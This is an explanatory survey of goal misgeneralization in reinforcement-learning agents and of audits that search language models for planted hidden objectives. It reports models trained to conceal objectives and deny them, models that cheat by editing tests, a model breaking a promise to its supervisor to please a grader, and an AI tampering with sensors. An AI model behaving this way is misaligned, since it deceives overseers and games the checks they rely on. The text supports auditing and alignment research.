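### What happens when the coin moves

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

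The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, which might suggest that they had weakly learned to seek coins. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) makes this less likely. It found that a standard trained agent did only 3.63% better than a simple program that moves right and jumps at random, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference. In one case, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

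Agents of this type have two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward to guide the actor's training. An auditor looking for a unit that represents the goal might start with the critic. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's predictions on 950 images and found them much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. In levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through, the prediction peaked just before the wall. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, though it should have stopped there if it had been seeking the wall.

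The critic's output would therefore mislead an auditor twice. In training it looks like a coin detector, but it responds to the wall. An auditor who discovered this would then predict that the agent seeks walls, which is also wrong.

Breaking the correlation in a few training levels mostly solves the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents were far more likely to go after it in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

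This is encouraging, but the remedy only helps designers who know which correlation to break, and it doesn't always work so quickly. In a similar experiment with mazes, agents learned to go to the top right-hand corner, where the cheese had always been. They kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area during training.

Goal misgeneralization is hard to correct partly because rare levels have little effect on average reward. If the coin and the wall are apart in one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward, so training may stop before correcting it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimizing the agent's largest shortfall in reward on any level instead of its average shortfall, so that failure on one kind of level matters even if that kind is rare. In theory this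 prevents goal misgeneralization, while approximately maximizing average reward doesn't. In the paper's grid-world experiments, methods based on this idea were more robust than training on randomized levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods can correct a confusion only if the level generator can produce levels that expose it.

### A coin detector in a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun agent that completed all but about one in 200 levels. They combined the channels of one layer into a smaller set of directions and labelled each direction from the image patches that activated it most. One direction detected coins and others detected walls. Activation maximization didn't help, because beyond the first layer it produced only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers suspect that the network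 recognizes objects from small configurations of pixels, which would work on images from the game but could behave unpredictably on other images.

The agent's mistakes revealed responses that the labels would not have suggested. The critic's estimate of the chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall and the network mistook it for a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, one of the game's obstacles. The researchers labelled one direction "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", so even its label includes two kinds of input.

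They also tested whether the buzzsaw detector affects what the agent does. After they edited the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. By that comparison, the edit made the agent only

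$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 39\%$$

blind. Further editing got to about 50% at most without damaging other abilities, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws. The edit is still strong evidence that the detector affects the agent's actions. It doesn't show that the agent seeks what the detector represents, and here the agent plainly does the opposite.

Hilton and colleagues also found that agents trained on more varied levels had features that were easier to interpret. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features they examined to be interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and not completely blind, but the difference is large. Even so, interpretable features don't show which goal the agent has learned. Random layouts train the network to recognize coins and walls wherever they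 appear, but as long as every coin is at the end of its level, training doesn't favor pursuing the coin over reaching the end.

### Editing the cheese in a maze agent's network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The agent had trained in mazes with cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge.

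The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the path, predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

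The researchers looked at the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else that affects its actions.

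The researchers then edited one of the 11 channels by hand, setting a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value at a place with no cheese. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to a target. Averaged over targets in small mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a path of ten steps, a mean of 0.65 per step gives about a 1.3% chance of following the whole path without a detour. Real cheese at the target attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, so the network must have other ways to detect cheese.

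Editing tests the auditor's premise that the channels affect the agent's actions, which they clearly do. It can't test the premise that only cheese activates them, because the researchers set the activation themselves.

The channels also don't appear to represent how strongly the agent seeks cheese. Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. When they removed this difference from the network's activations, the agent became less likely to go to the cheese, often acting as if it could not see it. But adding the difference a second time didn't make the agent more likely to go there. This is what one would expect if the channels represent where the cheese is and something else determines whether the agent goes to it. Adding a similar difference for the top right-hand corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't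 keep the agent away.

The experiment doesn't show what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, criticizes such work more broadly for finding representations of concepts without explaining the algorithm that uses them. Polysemantic units aren't necessarily what prevents such an explanation. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), single channels matched the agent's moves somewhat better than sparse features did.

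An explanation that passes many tests may still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learned a mathematical operation. One team published an explanation of how the networks work, a second argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

### Agents that pursue part of a goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how agents divide a goal into its features. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 96 of which later trained on a second object. They then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colours and shapes it had never trained on.

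The agents' choices were consistent enough that, in about 90% of the pairs the researchers had set aside, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Agents often pursued objects that shared only one feature with their goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

Brown and Young propose a model in which training raises the value of all the goal's features at once, and more noticeable features gain more. Write $s_i$ for how noticeable feature $i$ is. In the simplest case, where the agent starts with no preferences and doesn't confuse different features, the model gives an object $x$ this share of the goal $g$'s value:

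$$\frac{V(x)}{V(g)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in x \cap g} s_i^2}{\sum_{i \in g} s_i^2}$$

Suppose that shapes are twice as noticeable as colours. After training on a red cross, four fifths of its value comes from being a cross and one fifth from being red. If the agent then trains on a black cross, that object already has a value of 0.8, so only the remaining 0.2 is left to learn, and the two features divide it in the same proportion:

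| Training | Cross | Red | Black | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Black cross | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

In this example, an agent whose latest training rewarded only black crosses would still prefer red ones. The experiments showed the same general pattern. Values from the first stage persisted, features common to both stages gained value, and the second goal's new features gained less than they would have otherwise. Brown and Young fitted their full model, which also allows for confusion between features, only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well. All the agents had the same type of network and trained on similar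 mazes.

Which feature matters most probably depends on the details. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so here colour mattered more than shape.

In another maze, the agent needs keys to open chests but gets a reward only for the chests. After training in mazes with more chests than keys, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, even where there were far more keys than it could use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it already has. Whatever detects keys in this network apparently responds to those pictures as well. During training this would have caused little trouble, because the agent soon used up its keys.

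Language models can show a similar attraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid presented as text. They could roughly decode the positions of the model and the goal from the model's activations, and its actions were broadly consistent with those decoded positions. But the model picked up a useless key in 17% of trials. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

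The effect on performance was small. In the grids with the useless key, more than 97% of the model's moves were still optimal. The experiment shows that one can find the intended goal in a model's activations while something else also influences its actions, but it doesn't show that the key activates the same units as the goal.

### When several response clusters are what the designers wanted

Finding several clusters is not evidence that training failed, because any realistic goal has facets, just as a grocery store does. An agent meant to collect coins should respond to gold coins, silver coins and coins half hidden behind an enemy.

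The important question is whether the clusters together match the intended goal. Let $G$ be the set of situations the designers want the agent to bring about, and $S$ the set of situations that strongly activate the unit. The two can differ because $S$ includes situations outside $G$, such as a wall without a coin, or because it omits situations in $G$, such as a coin without a wall. Either error can occur with any number of clusters. For example, a unit that responds only to coins beside walls may have a single cluster and still miss most of $G$.

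This comparison requires knowing what $G$ contains, which can't be learned from the network. Barez and colleagues point out that someone can understand a model's mechanisms without knowing what it should value. The training data may not show what $G$ contains either. If an agent trained on yellow lines later chooses a yellow gem, it has made a mistake only if its designers wanted lines rather than yellow things.

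Even a perfect match between the two sets may not be enough if the agent chooses between options by how strongly they activate the unit. If gold coins produce an activation of 8 and silver coins 6, the agent will always choose gold over silver, even if the designers value both equally and this small difference between facets hardly matters for recognition.

### Is a good concept safe to optimize?

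People disagree about how serious such imperfections are. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that AI systems trained to have human-like goals may end up close enough to avoid disaster, since humans also differ in their values, and that more training data should make the difference smaller.

Grace is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's older argument that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could make the result worthless. Grace replies that human faces are fragile by this standard too, since a face without a nose doesn't look human, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Children make that mistake when they draw from memory, but programs that learn from many examples make smaller errors, and Grace sees no reason to expect those to be catastrophic.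 Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share the goals of its training.

Critics reply that "small" can mean two different things. Let $U$ be the true value of a plan and $V$ the value the AI has learned to assign. If the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any plan, choosing the plan with the highest $V$ is safe. Write $x$ for that plan and $y$ for the truly best one. Then

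$$U(x) \ge V(x) - \varepsilon \ge V(y) - \varepsilon \ge U(y) - 2\varepsilon,$$

so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. But accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't guarantee this. The learned value may be nearly perfect almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few cases. The critics' main example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people rely on, so that everything looks fine to them when it isn't. A training process that rewards whatever looks good would rate this highly.

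How much one bad case matters depends on how many plans the AI compares. Suppose one of a million possible plans is disastrous but gets the highest score. An AI that picks a plan at random has a one in a million chance of choosing it. If the AI takes the best-scoring of 1,000 random plans, the chance rises to about one in 1,000, and if it compares all the plans, it will always choose the disastrous one.

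A hidden response cluster in a unit that represents the goal can cause this kind of error. The theorems on maxima show that a unit's strongest input reveals little about its other responses. The difficulty here is the reverse, since a unit can respond well to ordinary inputs without revealing much about which input activates it most strongly.

The faces example supports both sides of the argument. A face generator produces typical faces, and even its single most probable image can be an ordinary face. But critics argue that an AI choosing the best plan is more like a program searching for the picture that a face detector rates highest. This kind of search is called activation maximization, and without a penalty for unnatural images it produces something that no person would recognize as a face. Grace mentions once seeing a generated face of neon green goo. One such face in thousands of pictures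 hardly matters, but it would matter a great deal if the selection rule favoured such faces.

Some of Grace's defenders answer that AI systems need not choose plans by pure maximization. They could draw from typical plans and favour the better ones, using the formula Zhou and colleagues apply to images. Each plan's probability would then be proportional to how common it is times $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is its score. Suppose that one typical plan in a million is disastrous but scores 10 points more than the others, which are equally good. With $\beta = 1$, the AI would choose the disastrous plan about 2% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it would choose it 99.8% of the time. Staying close to typical plans therefore offers some protection, but only while $\beta$ is small. It may also prevent the AI from finding plans much better than the ones people already use, which is a large part of the reason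 for building it.

Critics also object that an AI can learn a concept without acting on it. They expect an advanced AI to understand human values very well, as it will understand chemistry, but doubt that this understanding will determine what it does. The maze agent is a simple example, since its network detects the cheese but the agent often goes to the corner.

Grace is right that small errors need not be catastrophic, and success with faces is evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts from examples. But that evidence comes from typical cases, so it supports the premise that the unit responds to the goal much more strongly than it supports the premise that nothing else activates the unit. The critics, however, haven't shown that a particular AI has a disastrous error or will search hard enough to find it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models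 can exploit subtler gaps between what training measures and what its designers want, so an error that is harmless now may not stay harmless.

The same paper proposes testing a model on other measures of the intended goal, as well as on new examples of the measure used in training. In CoinRun, new levels with the coin at the end would be new examples, while levels with the coin somewhere else would be a different measure. An agent that ignores coins would pass the first test but fail the second.

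## Audits of language models trained to have a known objective

Researchers can plant a whole objective in a language model, instead of a single trigger. In auditing games, one team trains a model to have an objective and not reveal it, and other people or AI agents try to discover it with a fixed set of tools. As with trojans in image classifiers, the people who trained the model know what was planted. But an objective can affect behaviour in many situations, so an auditor may find one sign of it and stop there.

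### One objective with 52 signs

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of a person. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on fictional documents describing the biases, then trained it to exploit only some of them. The model went on to exploit others too. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and not just a list of separate habits.

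Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three could look inside the model and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretability tools and searches of the training data as key to the teams' success. Anthropic later rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the new version also resisted attempts to expose its objective through prompts alone.

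Sparse features helped because some of them were active in unexpected contexts. If a feature related to reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, an auditor has a reason to look further. The training data helped because the game's invented documents spelled out the biases, but an ordinary model's training data is unlikely to describe the goal the model will learn.

An auditor who reports that the model puts chocolate in recipes has correctly identified one of the 52 signs of its objective. An auditor who reports that the model tries to please reward models has found what the signs have in common, but can't predict the chocolate without also knowing what the model believes about reward models. A full account needs both the objective and the beliefs. One could test whether an auditor has found the general objective by teaching the model that reward models like something new and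 checking whether it starts doing that.

### Ten guesses at a hidden behaviour

Auditing a single model gives little evidence of how well audits work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models by planting 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each in four ways. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. All of them were then trained not to confess to it, using either a milder or a stronger form of this training.

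The auditor was an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. A run succeeded if a second language model judged that any of the ten captured the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tools in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
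| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | about 35% |
| The same, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool made the agent's results worse because the altered model often admitted to problems it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Petri's effect varied by behaviour. With its summaries, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but its detection of a bias about animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37.

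Sparse features gave little benefit on average but made a difference in individual cases. In one type of model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs without them and in 8 with them. Features related to AI governance and criticism of governments prompted it to ask about policy. In another model, which cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

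Some of the 14 behaviours occur only under a particular condition. One kind of model gives purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped, probably because the sparse features and most of the other internal evidence came from 50 generic prompts. If no prompt comes from an Anthropic researcher, features specific to such users would not be expected to be active, just as a dataset without inputs of kind B can't show that a unit responds to B. When the agent used a helper to have the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition. With this method, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two types of model with the milder training against confessing,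 and in 14 of 16 on the other.

The scoring is generous because the nine other guesses aren't penalised, so a success doesn't mean that the agent knew which guess was right. Someone who had read the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model, which is better than any tool achieved on average. The agent didn't have the list, but Sheshadri and colleagues have published it, so later agents may know it from their training.

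An agent can also succeed without fully describing when the behaviour occurs. The guess "gives only positive feedback" describes what the model does for Anthropic researchers but leaves out that condition, and the judging model determines whether the guess counts. The benchmark measures how often an agent recognizes the planted behaviour, and would need separate questions to measure whether the agent can identify the conditions for it.

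Every model in the benchmark has something to find, so the results don't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in its test. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that openly sabotaged Anthropic and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but two harmless models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

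### Asking questions about activations

One of the tools that uses a model's internals is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder words into the oracle's prompt and add an activation vector $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activations $h$ at each placeholder:

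$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the oracle's own activations. The rest of the prompt is a plain-language question, such as what secret word the model is hiding. The oracle trains on about a million examples in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, classifies text, or predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the examples come from models with planted secrets.

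In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the models followed hidden, encoded instructions, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Naming a secret word correctly gives the complete answer, because the word has no further conditions to discover.

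Conditions matter more in the second set of tests. The researchers trained models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and an auditing agent used the oracle's answers to describe how each model had changed. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the training. Higher scores required noticing that the model was misaligned or had some other problem. One of the six models behaved badly outside its subject. An agent that always named the subject but never noticed the wider problem would also average 2.

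The oracle often guesses wrong and is not trained to express doubt, so an auditor gets an equally confident answer whether the oracle has found the secret or made something up.

### Finding the feature for an objective that has already shown itself

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for features that set a model apart from others. They train one large set of sparse features on the activations of four language models together. When a new model arrives, they run the same text through all five models and use the four models' features $z$ to reconstruct the new model's activations $h$ as well as a linear map $D$ allows. The remainder is

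$$r = h - Dz.$$

A second sparse autoencoder, trained on $r$, then finds features for what the four other models don't account for. Features for things all five models do should mostly disappear from $r$, so an auditor has fewer features to search.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked features by how much more active the features were on transcripts that showed the objective than on those that didn't. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs, which used three random seeds for each of the two model families. On the Mistral models, the best such feature had an average rank of 12 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9 with a crosscoder that compared two models.

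The ranking starts from transcripts that already show the objective, such as advertisements for Lunaria Mousse. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can locate a feature for a known objective, which is easier than discovering the objective. The highest-ranked features in the mousse experiment were active on text such as "signature mousse cakes". Such features may represent the words the model produces when it pursues the objective, and may not show what prompts the model to pursue it.

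The comparison with the other methods isn't quite fair either. The researchers trained the autoencoder for $r$ on the same transcripts they used for the ranking, and in one case 59% of its training positions came from text that showed the objective. They trained the other methods on 400 million tokens. Part of the advantage may come from this difference in training data, and an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same transcripts would have been a useful control. The difference in rank also matters little to someone reading the top 20 features, who would usually see the right one with any of the three methods.

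Wu and Che then subtracted a mixture of the six highest-ranked directions while the model wrote. At the strongest setting, the share of answers that showed the planted objective fell from 100% to zero. On unrelated prompts the share was zero both before and after, so that result can't show that the subtraction left the rest of the model's behaviour intact. They acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic. Subtracting these directions can therefore stop the behaviour, though a large enough disturbance of another kind might also have done so.

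The method misses any goal that the reference models share, because those models' features would account for it and little of it would remain in $r$. Comparing a trojaned classifier with a normal one has the same weakness.

### How the planting affects the search

The way researchers train an objective into a model heavily affects how easy it is to find. Averaged over all tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their objective from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On this second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone.

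These models may also have differed in how strongly they showed the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to detect in some models than in others, and the ranking of the methods by ease of detection changed from quirk to quirk.

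Interpretability methods usually had more trouble finding the quirk when the researchers worked it into the data for one of the model's normal training stages instead of adding it afterwards. They also had trouble when a fresh model learned the quirk by imitating an altered model's responses. Activation oracles led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for those trained by imitation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which researchers often do to make such tests more realistic, had no consistent effect. It made the quirk clearly harder to find with activation oracles in two of eight comparisons and easier in two.

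In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) suggest that planted objectives can be easy to find because narrow training leaves a concept active even when it is irrelevant to the conversation. With the models that hide a secret word, an auditor can look at the concepts active just before the model answers and pick one that doesn't appear in the conversation. A similar strategy works on the models that exploit reward models. But when a phrase in the prompt causes a model to do something odd, the concept behind the behaviour is relevant to the conversation, so it doesn't stand out.

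### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

To avoid planted objectives, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary models and tested explanations of it by changing the prompt. Their procedure samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of which come from real conversations. An AI model picks out an unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

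For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a one-line function in 26 of 30 responses, giving the wrong range for its results. The function took two numbers called "max" and "min" but didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. The names had misled the model. After the agent renamed the numbers "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A separate AI model reads a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved by at most 15. An interpretability tool is useful in this test if it improves the model's predictions.

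None of the three tools tested, which were activation oracles, sparse features, and a method that describes activations in free text, did so on either of the two target models. The result was the same with predictors from three companies. The tools' evidence often changed the predictor's answer, but it was misleading about as often as helpful. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the free-text descriptions explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

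This is a serious negative result for reading activations, but its scope is limited. The predictor could read the activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Tools that trace how a model computes its answer might do better. Nobody knows the best achievable score, since some edits may have effects that no method could predict.

For someone who wants to know all the conditions under which a model does something, the test has an advantage over scoring a written description. A description that leaves out a condition will give wrong predictions for edits that affect that condition. But an agent proposes the edits based on its ideas about behaviour that has already occurred. If a model flatters only Anthropic researchers, an agent studying its conversations with other people might never think of adding "I work at Anthropic" to the prompt. Karvonen,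 Ong and colleagues don't treat their explanations as the truth, because many probably miss an important cause.

They also trained models to predict their own behaviour, which improved their predictions even on kinds of conversation that weren't in the training data. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted that behaviour just as well. The models had evidently learned general patterns in their behaviour, and there was no sign that they could access their own internals.

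### Does the model follow the grader or the developers?

Language models now also learn by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automated process, scores their work. The grader is supposed to reward what users and developers want. As long as it does, a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to do what people want. Similarly, in CoinRun, an agent that seeks the coin behaves like one that seeks the wall when the coin is always next to the wall.

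Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. The first copy learns that the grader prefers one thing, $f$, and the developers prefer the opposite. The second copy learns the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies do $f$, the measure is

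$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model tends to follow the grader, and a negative value means it tends to follow the developers. The documents describe only what each side prefers, not how models respond, so the copies have no example of a response to imitate.

If the prompt states the grader's preference, a capable model may recognize this as a test and do what it infers the tester wants. Teaching the model only the grader's preference is also ambiguous, because a model that aims to please its developers could infer that they share it. When the researchers planted the aim of pleasing OpenAI's leaders and then taught the model that European law required a certain coding style, the model inferred that the leaders must support the law and adopted the style. Setting two preferences against each other removes this ambiguity.

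Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. They used coding style questions with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The measure nearly always pointed to the objective the model was trained to have. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the original model already favouring the grader and to this training being the least successful of the three. Both explanations are plausible, but they also mean that the sign of $\Delta$ is less reliable than a change in it.

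The researchers then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences in conflicts between users, leaders and European law changed comparatively little. Later versions are therefore unlikely to have just learned more from the documents, although the trend was weak or uncertain in some sets of tasks.

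A further experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

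In the second condition, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time even though it had learned that OpenAI's leaders preferred a finished task. A model that follows the grader can therefore look very honest when the grader rewards honesty. Testing it under only one grader would not reveal how much its honesty depends on the reward. The late version showed a similar difference in a second task, where it could falsify a report.

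The method also detected a change in two models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded the models for passing coding tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one question about coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader tendency to please the grader.

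### What changing beliefs adds to inspecting units

If an auditor found a unit in o3 that is active whenever the model considers its grader, most of the premises in the inference from that unit to a goal would still need checking. The experiment with beliefs directly tests the last premise, that the model acts on what it thinks the grader wants, without involving the unit. Unlike the feature atlas, the experiment doesn't need a normal model for comparison, so it could detect an aim that every current model shares.

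However, the auditor has to name the possible aims in advance, and the list may omit the real one. The CoinRun agent, for example, turned out to be seeking neither the coin nor the wall. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with three alternatives, and they acknowledge that something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than any of them. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the grader may not influence the model, or the model may not have recalled the documents during the task, as often happened in some settings.

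Inspecting units could suggest aims that nobody had thought of, but the evidence for this is limited. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool that describes activations had suggested a cause for a model's odd behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could propose the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Interventions on a model's internals can connect the two kinds of evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which pushing Claude Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the representation affects what the model does. But as with the cheese channels in the maze agent, this kind of intervention can't show what else activates the representation.

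The experiment with beliefs can also miss conditions. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, and they tested mostly short programming problems. A model might follow its developers on all of these problems but follow its grader on a kind of task that nobody tried.
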